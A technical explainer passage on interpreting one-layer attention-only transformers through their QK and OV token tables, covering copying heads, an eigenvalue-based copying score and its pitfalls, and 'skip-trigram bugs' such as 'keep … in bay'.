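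Some models add position vectors to the embeddings, so position also affects the values. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studies one-layer, one-head attention-only models of this kind and splits both the QK and the OV calculation into a token part and a position part. Even with this split, a label such as "previous-token head" may describe only part of what a head does. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that such a head in a deeper model puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token.

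### Billions of entries

A single OV matrix has 2.5 billion entries, which would take 79 years to read at one entry per second. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the matrix takes up 10 gigabytes, and the heads' 24 tables together take up 240 gigabytes.

The computational part of this problem is easy to solve. The two thin factors behind each table have 64 numbers each per token, or 6.4 million in all, so Elhage and colleagues recommend keeping the factors separate wherever possible. Computing one column then takes only 3.2 million multiplications, and a search for the largest entries can go through the table in blocks without storing all of it. Such shortcuts can introduce errors if applied carelessly. The trace of a matrix product (the sum of its diagonal entries) stays the same if the two factors swap places, but the team's software wrongly applied a similar rule to a measure of a matrix's overall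 size. This caused errors in a diagram of a two-layer model, which they later corrected.

Choosing which entries to read is harder than computing the table. A list of the 100 largest entries covers 0.000004% of the table, and the largest entries aren't necessarily the most important. Training barely constrains the entries for two tokens that never occur in the same text, so a large entry may have no effect on any ordinary prediction, while a small entry for a very common pair can matter more. Multiplying entries by the frequency of the tokens would help, but it would also hide the unusual cases that make the weights worth inspecting.

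### Scores that can't be compared

Another problem with QK entries affects the third step of the procedure. The softmax normalizes each row of the QK matrix separately, so adding the same number to a whole row doesn't change the attention pattern. But it can change the procedure's ranking, because the procedure fixes a source and ranks destinations down a column, comparing entries from different rows.

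In the four-token example, every entry in the row for "whisper" as a destination is 0. If we add 10 to all of them, "whisper" still divides its attention equally and every prediction stays the same. But "whisper" becomes the top destination for every source, so the procedure returns "whisper … whisper “" instead of "whisper … , “". A head with a few spare dimensions can easily learn such a constant, because it only needs one dimension in which all tokens have the same key.

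Subtracting each row's average removes the constant, but Elhage and colleagues say there is no clear right answer on whether the average should count all tokens equally or weight them by frequency. The effect of a score also depends on the length of the text. If "whisper" scores 4 more than every other token, it gets 85% of the attention among 10 others, but only 2.6% among the 2,047 others in these models' full context. Ranking the sources within a single destination's row avoids comparing different rows, but it shows where a comma attends instead of which tokens attend to "whisper".

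Ranking outputs is safer because it compares entries within one column of the OV matrix, and differences within a column have a definite meaning, as they do in the bigram table.

### Heads that substitute for one another

Even a correctly ranked entry can mislead if another head contributes to the same skip-trigram. Suppose two heads both give "whisper" their full attention at a comma, and the best prediction requires raising the logit of the quotation mark by 4. The OV entries could be 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or 10 and −6, since each pair sums to 4 and so gives the same prediction. Someone who looked only at the second head would conclude that "whisper" has no effect in the first case, a moderate effect in the second, and a strong effect in the wrong direction in the third.

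Elhage and colleagues therefore warn that a weight of zero may only mean that another head performs that role instead. Weights are similarly ambiguous for source tokens that usually appear together. If "Israel" and "Israeli" tend to occur in the same articles, a head can put its weight for "nes" on either word or split it between them. The same problem arises in linear regression, where the data determine the combined effect of two correlated variables much more precisely than their separate effects.

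The heads don't always attend to the same places, so their combined effect depends on the text and can't be found by adding up their OV matrices. Two heads with the same attention pattern aren't necessarily duplicates either. In the deeper model studied in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, several heads attend to the previous token but read and write different parts of the residual stream, so together they can carry more information than any one of them.

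In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues discuss a related possibility, attention superposition, in which a model spreads its attention behaviours over several heads and each head takes part in several behaviours. A single head's tables would then contain fragments of many patterns. They describe this work as preliminary, but the effect had already appeared in a toy model.

### Whether anyone understands the model

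Elhage and colleagues say that whether they "fully understand" one-layer attention-only models depends on what this means. They compare their understanding to that of someone who has the weights of a giant linear regression, or a large database they can query. They know how the algorithm works, and every weight has a meaning in terms of tokens, but the model contains far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

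They also call the model a compressed Chinese room. In the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. On this view, a researcher who opens up the one-layer model is left with the rulebook, in the form of a giant pile of cards.

This seems a fair answer, although the comparison with linear regression holds exactly only when the attention weights are frozen. A database query has a definite answer, but the effect of "whisper" on a quotation mark depends on the other tokens in the text and on the other heads. The tables are useful for checking specific claims. Anyone who suspects that a model associates "Israel" with "Knesset" can look up the relevant entries and then test the prediction on a text. The tables also make it possible to find all the associations worth checking, but doing so takes a long time.

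In 2021, the team hoped that a suitable matrix decomposition could summarize the tables. *Interpreting LM Parameters*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, applies a similar idea to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It splits the weights into small components that Goodfire describes as highly interpretable. These components are parts of the weights, so they don't directly shorten a list of skip-trigrams.

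Skip-trigram tables are much easier to read when the vocabulary is small. *Explaining the Transformer Circuits Framework by Example* uses a one-layer attention-only model that predicts the highest integer in its input, and its token-to-token tables are small enough to show as pictures. A head can solve this task if its QK entries increase with the size of the source number and its OV matrix promotes whichever number the head attends to. Both patterns are easy to see in the pictures. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) defines the same two matrices for a model that must identify the recipient in a simplified, symbolic sentence.

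### A transformer that fits on a plane

Mahajne and Moldwin (2026), in *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, shrank the vectors as well as the vocabulary. Their model has one layer, one head and a width of 2, so every embedding, query, key and value is a point on a plane. It reads up to 8 tokens from a vocabulary of 12: the numbers 0 to 10 and a plus sign. Any token may follow a number, but the token after a plus sign must be the most recent even number. After "5 3 8 7 +", for example, the next token is 8.

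The model was trained on 2,000 random sequences, which took 10 to 15 minutes on a laptop. At the start, its top prediction after a plus sign was wrong about 90% of the time, as expected from guessing among 12 tokens. By the end, the error rate was close to zero.

Plotting the vectors showed how the model does this. The embeddings of the even numbers are spread out, those of the odd numbers lie close together, and the plus sign is far from both groups. This suits the task because the model has to tell the even numbers apart but can treat all odd numbers alike. The position vectors are arranged in order from the first position to the last.

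The model has 12 tokens and 8 positions, so its head has 96 possible inputs and the table of all query–key scores is 96 by 96. In the rows for the plus sign, scores are higher for even numbers than for odd ones, and higher for later positions than for earlier ones. The plus sign therefore attends mostly to the most recent even number. That number's value vector then moves the vector at the plus sign into a region of the plane where the model predicts the same number. Mahajne and Moldwin traced this on "4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +". The last plus sign attends to the 6 and ends up in the region for 6, while the earlier one ends up in the region for 4.

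Expressed as skip-trigrams, the rule consists of six copying patterns, "0 … + 0", "2 … + 2" and so on up to "10 … + 10", and a preference for recent tokens. Without that preference, the head would not favor 6 over 4 when both are in the text.

However, this model isn't attention-only, because the head is followed by an MLP with 32 hidden units. Going by the published dimensions, the MLP contains about 160 of the model's roughly 250 parameters, close to the two-thirds share in a standard transformer. Because of the MLP, the model has no exact OV matrix. The effect of a value depends on where the destination token's vector lies, so the same value can change the logits differently at a plus sign and at a 7. Mahajne and Moldwin therefore map the prediction at every point on the plane. The upper half favours no particular number, and the lower half contains one region for each even number. The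 map shows the MLP's results but not how the 32 units produce them, and Mahajne and Moldwin claim only "near-complete interpretability of the attention and embedding pathway", which is narrower than the study's title.

The study covers one model trained with one random seed, so another training run might arrange the plane differently. Mahajne and Moldwin also say that two dimensions would be too few for more complex rules, let alone for language. They knew the rule in advance, so they could check whether the geometry implemented it. Elhage and colleagues had to find out from the tables which patterns their models had learned, and a plot of 96 points is little help in doing that with a table of 2.5 billion entries.

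## Copying heads and the tests for copying

In the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues, most heads use a very large part of their capacity for copying. They raise the logit of the source token and, to a lesser degree, the logits of similar tokens. For the source token "perfect", for example, the top output was "perfect", and most of the other published lists of top outputs look similar.

### How a head copies

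Copying depends on both the OV and QK matrices of a head. The diagonal entries of the OV matrix, where the source and output tokens are the same, are mostly large and positive. In the QK matrix, a source token has high scores for the destination tokens that it could plausibly follow. If "perfect" appears earlier in the text, a later "looks" therefore attends to it, and the head makes a second "perfect" more likely.

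Suppose, with invented numbers, that the direct path gives "perfect" a probability of 1% after "looks". If the head puts half its attention on an earlier "perfect" and the diagonal entry is 4, the logit rises by 2 and the probability rises to about 7%. If the text contains no earlier "perfect", the probability stays near 1%. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* describes this kind of copying as a refinement of the bigram statistics, which the model can still use when there is nothing to copy.

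The QK matrix is useful here because the attention weights add up to 1, so any attention from "of" to "perfect" would leave less for tokens that could really come next. Even without the QK matrix, the direct path would keep implausible tokens unlikely. If "perfect" has a one-in-a-million chance of following "of", multiplying its odds by 7.4 makes no practical difference.

One "perfect" in the text raises the probability the model gives to another, even though its weights don't change. Elhage and colleagues call this a very primitive kind of in-context learning, the ability of a language model to adapt to the text it is given. Copying improves predictions because a word that has appeared once in a text, especially a name or a technical term, is much more likely than usual to appear again.

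This copying is primitive because the head does not take into account how the token was used earlier in the text. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* gives an invented sentence about a panting dog that ends "it was a hot". Since "hot dog" is a common bigram, a copying head can attend from "hot" back to "dog" and promote "dog", although the right word is "day". Other heads or the direct path may outweigh the mistake.

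Copying also depends on what the model learned in training about which tokens can follow which. In an example from Quanta Magazine (2022), the invented name "Gigamuru" follows the word "Doctor" in a text. The name never appeared in training, so a one-layer model has not learned to predict it after a later "Doctor". Looking up what followed the earlier "Doctor" is the induction task, which requires a second layer. However, a real tokenizer would split the name into familiar pieces, and a head could still copy a piece that often follows the one before it.

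*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured in-context learning as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. In models with two or more layers, the difference reached about 0.4, which corresponds to giving the correct token about 1.5 times the probability at the later position. In the one-layer model, the difference stayed small. One-layer models also have copying heads, so these heads evidently account for little of the improvement in deeper models. However, the measure doesn't count anything a model gains from the first 50 tokens.

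### Words that the tokenizer splits

Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word after it, so " Ralph", with its space, is a single token. A word at the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark has no space before it. This form is rare enough that the vocabulary often has no token for it, so the tokenizer splits "Ralph" into "R" and "alph".

Ordinary copying can't help with the second piece. At "R", the model needs to predict "alph", but the earlier text may contain only " Ralph", which is a different token. Elhage and colleagues found heads that handle this case in three steps:

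1. The current token is the fragment "R".
2. The QK matrix directs attention from "R" to earlier tokens that could be the complete word, such as " Ralph".
3. The OV entry for the source " Ralph" and the output "alph" raises the logit of "alph".

The resulting skip-trigram is " Ralph … R alph". Some heads appear to specialize partly in such words. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the induction task, because the head finds an earlier "R" and predicts what followed it. A single layer can do this only because " Ralph" contains both pieces in one token.

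### The eigenvalue test

Reading lists of top entries is a slow way to decide whether a head copies, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a single number. They used the eigenvalues of the OV matrix $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$. A vector $v$ is an eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ if

$$M v = \lambda v .$$

Here, $v$ is a weighted combination of tokens. If $\lambda$ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same tokens in the same proportions. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, so they describe two opposed groups, such as singular and plural words. Attending to one group raises the logits of its own members and lowers those of the other group.

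The copying score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values:

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|} .$$

The score is 1 if all nonzero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. Some eigenvalues may be complex, but these come in pairs $a + bi$ and $a - bi$, so their imaginary parts cancel in the numerator and increase the denominator. For example, suppose a head always promotes the wrong colour. "Red" promotes "green", "green" promotes "blue" and "blue" promotes "red", each by 1. The eigenvalues are 1 and −0.5 ± 0.87i, which add up to 0, so the score is 0.

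Computing the eigenvalues of a 50,000 by 50,000 matrix directly would be extremely slow. But $M$ is a product $AB$, where $A = W_U W_O$ has 64 columns and $B = W_V W_E$ has 64 rows. If $ABv = \lambda v$ and $\lambda$ isn't zero, multiplying both sides by $B$ gives

$$BA\,(Bv) = \lambda\,(Bv),$$

so $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $BA$, which is only 64 by 64. The other 49,936 eigenvalues of $M$ are zero and don't affect the score. Standard methods take time proportional to the cube of the matrix size, so the smaller matrix is nearly 500 million times faster.

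In the one-dimensional "whisper" head described earlier, $BA$ is a single number, the sum of $v \times u$ over the four tokens, which is 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 + 0 + 0 = −3. The head's copying score is therefore −1. This fits its OV matrix, in which "whisper" and "road" each lower their own logit.

### Ten of twelve heads

Elhage and colleagues applied the test to a one-layer model with 12 heads and found that 10 of them were copying to a significant degree. Inspecting the tables by hand led to the same conclusion.

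A model with random weights would give a very different result. The closest well-studied case is the Ginibre matrix, whose entries are independent random numbers from a normal distribution. Its eigenvalues are as likely to be negative as positive, and many are complex. The OV matrices of the team's randomly initialized models showed roughly the same distribution. For a 64 by 64 Ginibre matrix, the sum of the eigenvalues is typically within about 8 of zero and the sum of their absolute values is about 340, so the score usually lies between −0.05 and 0.05.

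So chance can't explain a group of heads with strongly positive scores. But scoring higher than random weights is only weak evidence of copying, because training could in principle produce positive eigenvalues in heads that do something else.

### Positive eigenvalues without copying

Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues even though some tokens lower their own logits. A small example has two tokens, "salt" and "pepper":

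| Output | source "salt" | source "pepper" |
|---|---|---|
| salt | −1 | 4 |
| pepper | −2 | 5 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so the copying score is 1, the highest possible, even though attending to "salt" lowers the logit of "salt" by 1.

This happens because the eigenvectors, (2, 1) with eigenvalue 1 and (1, 1) with eigenvalue 3, are only 18 degrees apart. "Salt" alone is (1, 0), which equals (2, 1) − (1, 1). The matrix leaves (2, 1) unchanged but triples (1, 1), giving (2, 1) − (3, 3) = (−1, −2). If the eigenvectors were at right angles, positive eigenvalues would guarantee that no token lowered its own logit.

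Matrices whose eigenvectors can't be chosen at right angles are called non-normal. Li (2026) points out in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* that the eigenvalues of such a matrix control only its long-run behaviour, when it is applied repeatedly. Li studies attention patterns across many layers, but the same mathematics applies to OV matrices. A one-layer model uses each OV matrix only once, so this long-run behaviour doesn't occur.

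In this example, attending to "salt" lowers the logit of "pepper" more than that of "salt", so after the softmax "salt" becomes more likely relative to "pepper" and less likely only relative to the rest of the vocabulary. Exchanging the 4 and the −2 leaves the eigenvalues at 1 and 3, but attending to "salt" now lowers the logit of "salt" by 1 and raises that of "pepper" by 4. This multiplies the odds of "pepper" against "salt" by about 148.

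Positive eigenvalues still mean that a matrix copies on average. The eigenvalues sum to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), which is 4 in both versions, so tokens raise their own logits by 2 on average. But this average counts rare and common tokens equally. If the head attended to "salt" nine times as often as to "pepper", the average effect on the attended token's own logit would be 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4.

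The test can also miss copying. In the split-word case, the important entry links " Ralph" to "alph", so it lies off the diagonal. A matrix containing only that entry has no nonzero eigenvalues, so its score is undefined.

### Other tests

One alternative is to look at the diagonal entries themselves. Elhage and colleagues found that these entries were strongly skewed towards positive values, as expected. Unlike the eigenvalue score, the diagonal shows which tokens are exceptions.

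Adding a constant to a whole column of the matrix can change both measures, but it doesn't change the head's predictions because the softmax ignores it. For example, a head that copies two tokens perfectly might have 1s on the diagonal of its matrix and 0s elsewhere. Subtracting 3 from every entry changes the diagonal entries to −2 and the eigenvalues to −5 and 1, so the score falls from 1 to −0.67. Subtracting each column's average before running the test solves this problem, but not the one with "salt" and "pepper". After the exchange, the matrix still scores 1 with its column averages removed, even though "salt" still lowers its own logit.

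Another option is to count how often a token promotes itself more than any other token. This count depends only on the order of the entries within a column, so adding a constant to the column doesn't affect it. Elhage and colleagues also suggest counting any token that is among the $k$ tokens it promotes most, since variants of the same word with different capitalization or a space may rank above it.

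A stricter count also has a weakness with heads that copy a property instead of a word. In models slightly larger than the ones discussed here, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model predict pronouns and verb forms. In a simplified example, "he" and "his" each raise the logits of both "he" and "his" by 1 and lower those of "she" and "her" by 1, while "she" and "her" do the reverse. This head's only nonzero eigenvalue is 4, so it gets a perfect eigenvalue score, but no word raises its own logit more than its partner's.

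| OV matrix | Eigenvalue score | Diagonal entries | Tokens that promote themselves most |
|---|---|---|---|
| "salt" and "pepper", after the exchange | 1 | −1 and 5 | 1 of 2 |
| perfect copying, minus 3 | −0.67 | −2 and −2 | 2 of 2 |
| gender | 1 | all 1 | 0 of 4 (all tied) |

The best test for copying depends on whether the gender head should count as copying, a question Elhage and colleagues left open. They kept the eigenvalue score as a working measure because, on their models, it agreed with manual inspection and the other tests.

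Later work adapted these tests to deeper models, where earlier layers change a token's vector before a head reads it. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) takes the vector after the first MLP, applies a head's OV matrix and the unembedding, and checks whether a chosen token's logit is among the five highest. The test measures copying if the chosen token is the input token, and finds heads that count upwards if it is the number after the input.

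*ReDeEP* (2024) estimates the share of positive eigenvalues from the trace, on the grounds that finding the eigenvalues of such large matrices takes a lot of computation. The 64 by 64 shortcut greatly reduces that computation, so there is less need to avoid it. The trace is also only the numerator of the copying score, so it can be large just because a head has large weights. *ReDeEP* refines the estimate with Gershgorin's theorem, which places every eigenvalue within a certain distance of some diagonal entry. That distance is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in the row. With 50,000 tokens, even entries of 0.01 add up to 500, so a diagonal entry of 4 would give almost no information about the sign of a nearby eigenvalue.

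Olsson and colleagues tested behaviour instead of weights by running heads on random tokens and measuring how much each head raised the logits of the tokens it attended to. In small attention-only models, the results correlated well with the eigenvalue score. The behavioural test also works in models with MLPs. In a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, a head that repeated earlier text word for word scored 0.89, while one that helped translate between English, French and German scored only 0.20. The test measures literal copying, whereas the translation head attends to a word in one language and promotes its counterpart in another.

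A head with a high score on the OV matrix is useful only if it also attends to the right token. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* makes this point about heads that retrieve information from a text. It calculates what a head adds to the logits from each source position, using both the attention weight and the OV step.

### Finding failures with the copying score

*Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) used negative eigenvalue scores to confirm that the second-layer heads of a small transformer were negative copying heads, which subtract the vectors they attend to. Some heads in larger language models also suppress copying.

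An experiment with toy transformers used negative scores to predict where the models would fail. The task was to predict 24-letter sequences, each a random block of six letters repeated four times, such as ABCDEFABCDEFABCDEFABCDEF. The experimenter trained attention-only models with four heads and 5,000 to 10,000 parameters. One had a single layer, one had two layers, and one had a single layer with "smeared" keys, which mix each token's key with the previous token's key. Smearing lets a single layer perform the induction task.

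The copying score works for any table whose rows and columns are the same tokens, so the experimenter also applied it to the direct path. The score was very close to −1 in all three models, which suggested that the direct path made each letter less likely to follow itself. This is usually sensible, because a random letter matches the one before it only 1 time in 26. But it should fail on blocks with doubled letters, such as AABBCC, which the task allows.

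The models did much worse on such sequences. The smeared one-layer model's loss rose from 1.24 on ordinary test sequences to 2.31, and the two-layer model's rose from 1.40 to 2.31. This check was needed to confirm the prediction because a score of −1 doesn't guarantee that every letter lowers its own logit.

Two heads in the smeared model also scored fairly close to −1. They attended to the last few letters and made them less likely. Ruling out a few letters helps noticeably when there are only 26, but ruling out a few tokens would help much less with a vocabulary of 50,000. The direct path's negative score would be impossible with tied weights, because $W_E^T W_E$ has no negative eigenvalues and would always score 1.

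## Skip-trigram bugs and where they come from

Copying suits an attention head because the token to promote is the source token itself, whatever the current token is. In many phrases, however, the best prediction also depends on the current token. For example, "keep that in" often continues with "mind", and "keep them at" often continues with "bay". A single head can't learn both phrases without also promoting "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues call these unwanted combinations skip-trigram bugs.

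### One list of changes per source

Let $a$ be the source token, $b$ the destination and $c$ the output. If the rest of the text stays the same, the attention that $b$ pays to $a$ depends only on these two tokens. The OV entry depends only on $a$ and $c$. The head's effect on the logit of $c$ is the product of the two, which gives it the form

$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\, f_2(a,c).$$

No factor contains both $b$ and $c$. The source token "keep" has one column in the OV matrix, which is a fixed list of 50,000 logit changes. The destination token can only multiply the whole list by a number between 0 and 1.

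Suppose, with invented numbers, that the OV entries for "mind" and "bay" in the "keep" column are both 5. The head then makes these changes:

| Destination | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.8 | 4 | 4 |
| at | 0.4 | 2 | 2 |
| of | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the entry for "bay" from 5 to 1 would reduce the unwanted addition after "in" from 4 to 0.8, but it would also reduce the wanted addition after "at" from 2 to 0.4.

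No other choice of entries avoids the problem, because only differences between logits matter. If the OV entries for "mind" and "bay" are $m$ and $y$, attending to "keep" changes the difference between their logits by $0.8\,(m - y)$ after "in" and by $0.4\,(m - y)$ after "at". Attention weights are never negative, so both changes have the same sign. If "keep" raises "mind" relative to "bay" after "in", as it should, it also does so after "at", where "bay" is the correct completion.

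A few more dimensions would have removed the unwanted "road" skip-trigram from the one-dimensional head, but adding dimensions can't remove this bug. With 50,000 dimensions, the "keep" column could contain any list of numbers, but the head would still use the same list after both "in" and "at". Storing a separate value for every combination of source, destination and output would take 125 trillion entries, while the QK and OV matrices have 5 billion in total.

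### The direct path keeps the ratio

When the two OV entries are equal, "keep" has no effect on the choice between "mind" and "bay", which then depends on the direct path. Suppose the bigram table gives "mind" a probability of 0.1% after "in" and "bay" 0.01%. Adding 4 to both logits multiplies each word's odds relative to the remaining tokens by about 55. After the softmax, the probabilities are about 5.2% and 0.52%, so the ratio is still 10 to 1.

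The head makes "keep … in bay" about 50 times more likely, but "mind" remains far more likely than "bay". The head raises the probability of words that complete a phrase with "keep", and the direct path ranks "mind" above "bay" because "in mind" is the more common pair. This works well as long as the bigram table ranks the outputs correctly.

### Why the bug can still lower the loss

Suppose that "mind" follows "keep … in" 5% of the time and "bay" never does. Raising the logit of "mind" by 4 reduces the average surprisal by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. Because probabilities must sum to 1, raising "mind" and "bay" also adds 0.057 to the surprisal at every such position. The net reduction is 0.143. A head that could raise "mind" alone would reduce the average surprisal by 0.148, so the bug loses 0.005, or about 3% of the possible reduction.

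With these numbers, the head lowers the loss after "in" whenever "mind" follows more than 1.4% of the time, and it can also help with "keep … at bay". Elhage and colleagues think the model is probably better off with the bug. Assigning the two phrases to different heads would remove the conflict, but the model has only a dozen heads for thousands of source tokens.

The trade-off gets worse if the bigram table doesn't distinguish the outputs. If "bay" were as common after "in" as "mind" is, both would have a probability of about 4.9%. The bug would then add 0.05 to the loss, about a third of the possible benefit, but the head would still lower the loss overall.

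Training also doesn't have to leave the two OV entries equal. It adjusts each entry until the gains and losses balance. The derivative of the loss with respect to a logit is the predicted probability minus the actual one. If training can adjust the OV entry for "bay" freely, and $n_b$ is the share of training positions where "keep" is a source for the destination $b$, the loss is lowest when

$$\sum_b n_b\, A_b\, \big( q(\text{bay} \mid \text{keep}, b) - p(\text{bay} \mid \text{keep}, b) \big) = 0 .$$

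Here $A_b$ is the attention to "keep", $q$ is the model's probability and $p$ is the real frequency. The formula assumes that the attention is the same in every text. If only "in" and "at" attend to "keep", a model that overestimates "bay" after "in" must underestimate it after "at". For example, if "keep … in" is five times as common as "keep … at" and both destinations pay equal attention, an overestimate of 0.5 percentage points after "in" balances an underestimate of 2.5 points after "at". The compromise therefore makes the wrong phrase "keep … in bay" too likely and the correct phrase "keep … at bay" not likely enough.

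### Which phrases collide

A skip-trigram bug requires one source, at least two destinations, and outputs that suit one destination but not another. Phrases can share a word without meeting these conditions. "Keep … in mind" and "bear … in mind" have different sources, so they use different columns. "Keep … in mind" and "keep … in check" share a source and a destination, and both outputs are fine after "in".

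Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) calls skip-trigrams of this kind "OV-incoherent". One of its preliminary research notes describes small one-layer transformers trained on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. The models' embeddings and unembeddings were trivial, so the conflict couldn't come from representing a large vocabulary in low-dimensional vectors. When there were more incompatible skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reports that two heads can represent a large number of these skip-trigrams without any error.

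Within one head, if a source token has $n$ destinations and each needs its own output, the head promotes all $n^2$ combinations, and $n^2 - n$ of them are wrong. The number of bugs therefore grows quickly, from 2 with two intended phrases to 90 with ten.

But many combinations that the model never had to learn separately are harmless. The 16 skip-trigrams listed earlier for "perfect" arose in the same way, and most are acceptable English. "Looks", "is" and "are" can all come before "perfect", "super" or "pure", so the model loses little by ignoring which verb is the current token. It loses more with set phrases, which are much less flexible.

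### Words in pieces

Some of the strangest bugs involve names and code. The tokenizer often splits these into fragments, and each fragment usually combines with only a few others. If a head links one source token to two split words, it can predict the end of one word after the start of the other.

Elhage and colleagues give two examples. One has the source "Lloyd" and involves "Catherine", which they think refers to the writer and actress Catherine Lloyd Burns. The other involves QCanvas, a class for handling images in Qt, a popular programming library. Images of this kind are called pixmaps, so an earlier "pixmap" is a good clue that "Q" will continue as "QCanvas". The exact fragments depend on the tokenizer, but one plausible way of splitting the words gives these results:

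| Source | Wanted | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd | L + loyd, C + atherine | L + atherine, C + loyd |
| pixmap | P + ixmap, Q + Canvas | P + Canvas, Q + ixmap |

"L + loyd" is the copying of split words described earlier, and "C + atherine" is an association between two parts of a person's name. Each is useful alone, but a head that implements both also promotes "Latherine" and "Cloyd".

A nonsense word may increase the model's loss less than "in bay" does, even though it looks like a worse mistake. If the bigram table gives "atherine" a one-in-a-million chance after "L", adding 4 to its logit raises the probability to only 0.0055%. This increases the loss on the other tokens by about 0.00005, roughly a hundredth of the increase in the "in bay" example. The fragments are so specific that the direct path can rule out most wrong combinations.

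This protection is weaker when the head has to make a large change. A single letter such as "L" can continue in thousands of ways, so even the right fragment may start with a low probability. To raise "loyd" from 0.1% to 50%, the head must add 6.9 to its logit. If "atherine" gets the same addition, its probability rises from one in a million to about one in 2,000. A model generating a long article about someone called Lloyd could occasionally produce "Latherine", even though nothing in the article suggests that name.

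The tokenizer determines what these bugs look like, but it doesn't cause them. A vocabulary with single tokens for "Catherine" and "QCanvas" would eliminate the fragments in the table. "Keep … in bay" would remain, since each of its words is already a single token.

Elhage and colleagues slightly cherry-picked their examples for interest, but they say similar bugs are very common in the expanded weights of attention heads. They present the result as an early demonstration that interpretability can help explain a model's failures. However, the weights show only what a head promotes, and the rest of the model may outweigh it.

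### What counts as a bug

The head computes all four phrases in the same way, by multiplying an attention weight by an OV entry, so all four are equally valid skip-trigrams in a description of its weights. Nothing in the QK and OV matrices marks "keep … in bay" as a mistake. Telling the two correct phrases from the two bugs requires knowledge of English, just as recognizing "PCanvas" as an error requires some knowledge of Qt.

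Whether a skip-trigram counts as a bug can also depend on how well it fits a particular distribution of text. A warehouse manual might contain the instruction "keep the pallets in bay 12", and a model trained on many such manuals would benefit from "keep … in bay". That skip-trigram would then no longer be a bug, even with the same weights. Bugs that the direct path keeps rare may be safe to ignore when predicting the model's behaviour on ordinary articles. Ignoring them is riskier on unusual text, where the model may behave differently.

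Using the training loss can make the judgement less subjective. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies a similar distinction. A network that represents more input features than it has dimensions must let some features overlap. The overlap creates connections that exist in the network but either increase the loss or don't help to reduce it. The paper's toy model represents 100 features in 20 dimensions. One test removes a single weight and counts it as real if the loss increases by more than 0.0001, and as interference otherwise.

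This test could miss skip-trigram bugs if applied directly to an OV matrix. The entry for "keep" and "bay" improves predictions when the current token is "at" but worsens them when it is "in", and removing the entry changes both. If the improvement outweighs the harm, the test would count the entry as real. To catch the bug, the test would have to remove the effect of "keep" on "bay" only when the current token is "in". In the example above, this would lower the average surprisal at those positions by 0.005, so the test would identify the combination as a bug on that text.

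Olah and colleagues also compared two toy models trained from different random seeds. The real weights were positive in both models, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This comparison might not work for skip-trigram bugs either, because two separately trained heads that both learn "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must both promote the wrong combinations. Agreement between models therefore wouldn't show that a combination is useful.

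### Two open questions

Elhage and colleagues left open how much these bugs increase a model's loss and whether they persist in larger models. They expected other effects to hide the bugs only partly. No one appears to have published a measurement of either.

The loss from these bugs is hard to measure because doing so requires a standard for what the head should have done. Removing known bugs one by one would measure the harm they do, but would miss the many that nobody has listed. Comparing the head with a table that has an independent value for every combination of source, destination and output token would cover all of them. That table would be far too large for the whole vocabulary, so a practical study would have to use a limited set of common tokens. It would also have to retrain the other heads and the direct path, since they may have learned to compensate for the bugs.

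For larger models, there are reasons to expect fewer bugs. An MLP can combine the source with the current token, as in the quotation-mark example from *Weight-based Decomposition*. The MLP in that study is bilinear, meaning that it multiplies pairs of inputs together. For each output token $c$, it has an interaction matrix $B_c$, so attending to "keep" contributes a term proportional to

$$f_1(a,b)\, \big(W_{OV}\, e_a\big)^T B_c\, e_b ,$$

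where $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the embeddings of the source and the destination. Because $B_c$ and $e_b$ occur together, this term can favour "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". The MLP may add mistakes of its own, however. The same study found some strange bigrams with high values in the interaction matrices and suggested noise or low rank as possible reasons.

The closest evidence from a deeper model comes from Jermyn and colleagues, who trained a simplified replacement for single layers of an 18-layer transformer. Its 100,000 features could each move information through a weighted combination of the layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy, and its features connected seemingly unrelated tokens much more often. This resembles a skip-trigram bug, because a feature tied to one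 head has to use all of that head's attention, including attention that serves other patterns. The better results with several heads suggest that deeper models can correct some of these errors by combining heads, but the experiment didn't count wrong continuations or measure their effect on the model's predictions.

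## Why a one-layer transformer is more than a set of skip-trigrams

A source token's effect depends on the rest of the text as well as on the current token. Attention weights add up to 1, so when one token gets more attention, the others together get less. The QK and OV matrices don't show this directly, because each entry covers only one pair of tokens.

### What a table entry is worth

Let $s_j$ be the QK entry for the current token and the source at position $j$, and let $o_j$ be that source's OV entry for some output. The head adds

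$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j}\, o_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

to the output's logit. The numerator has a separate term for each source, as a set of skip-trigrams should. But the denominator contains every source in the text, so each one affects how much the others count.

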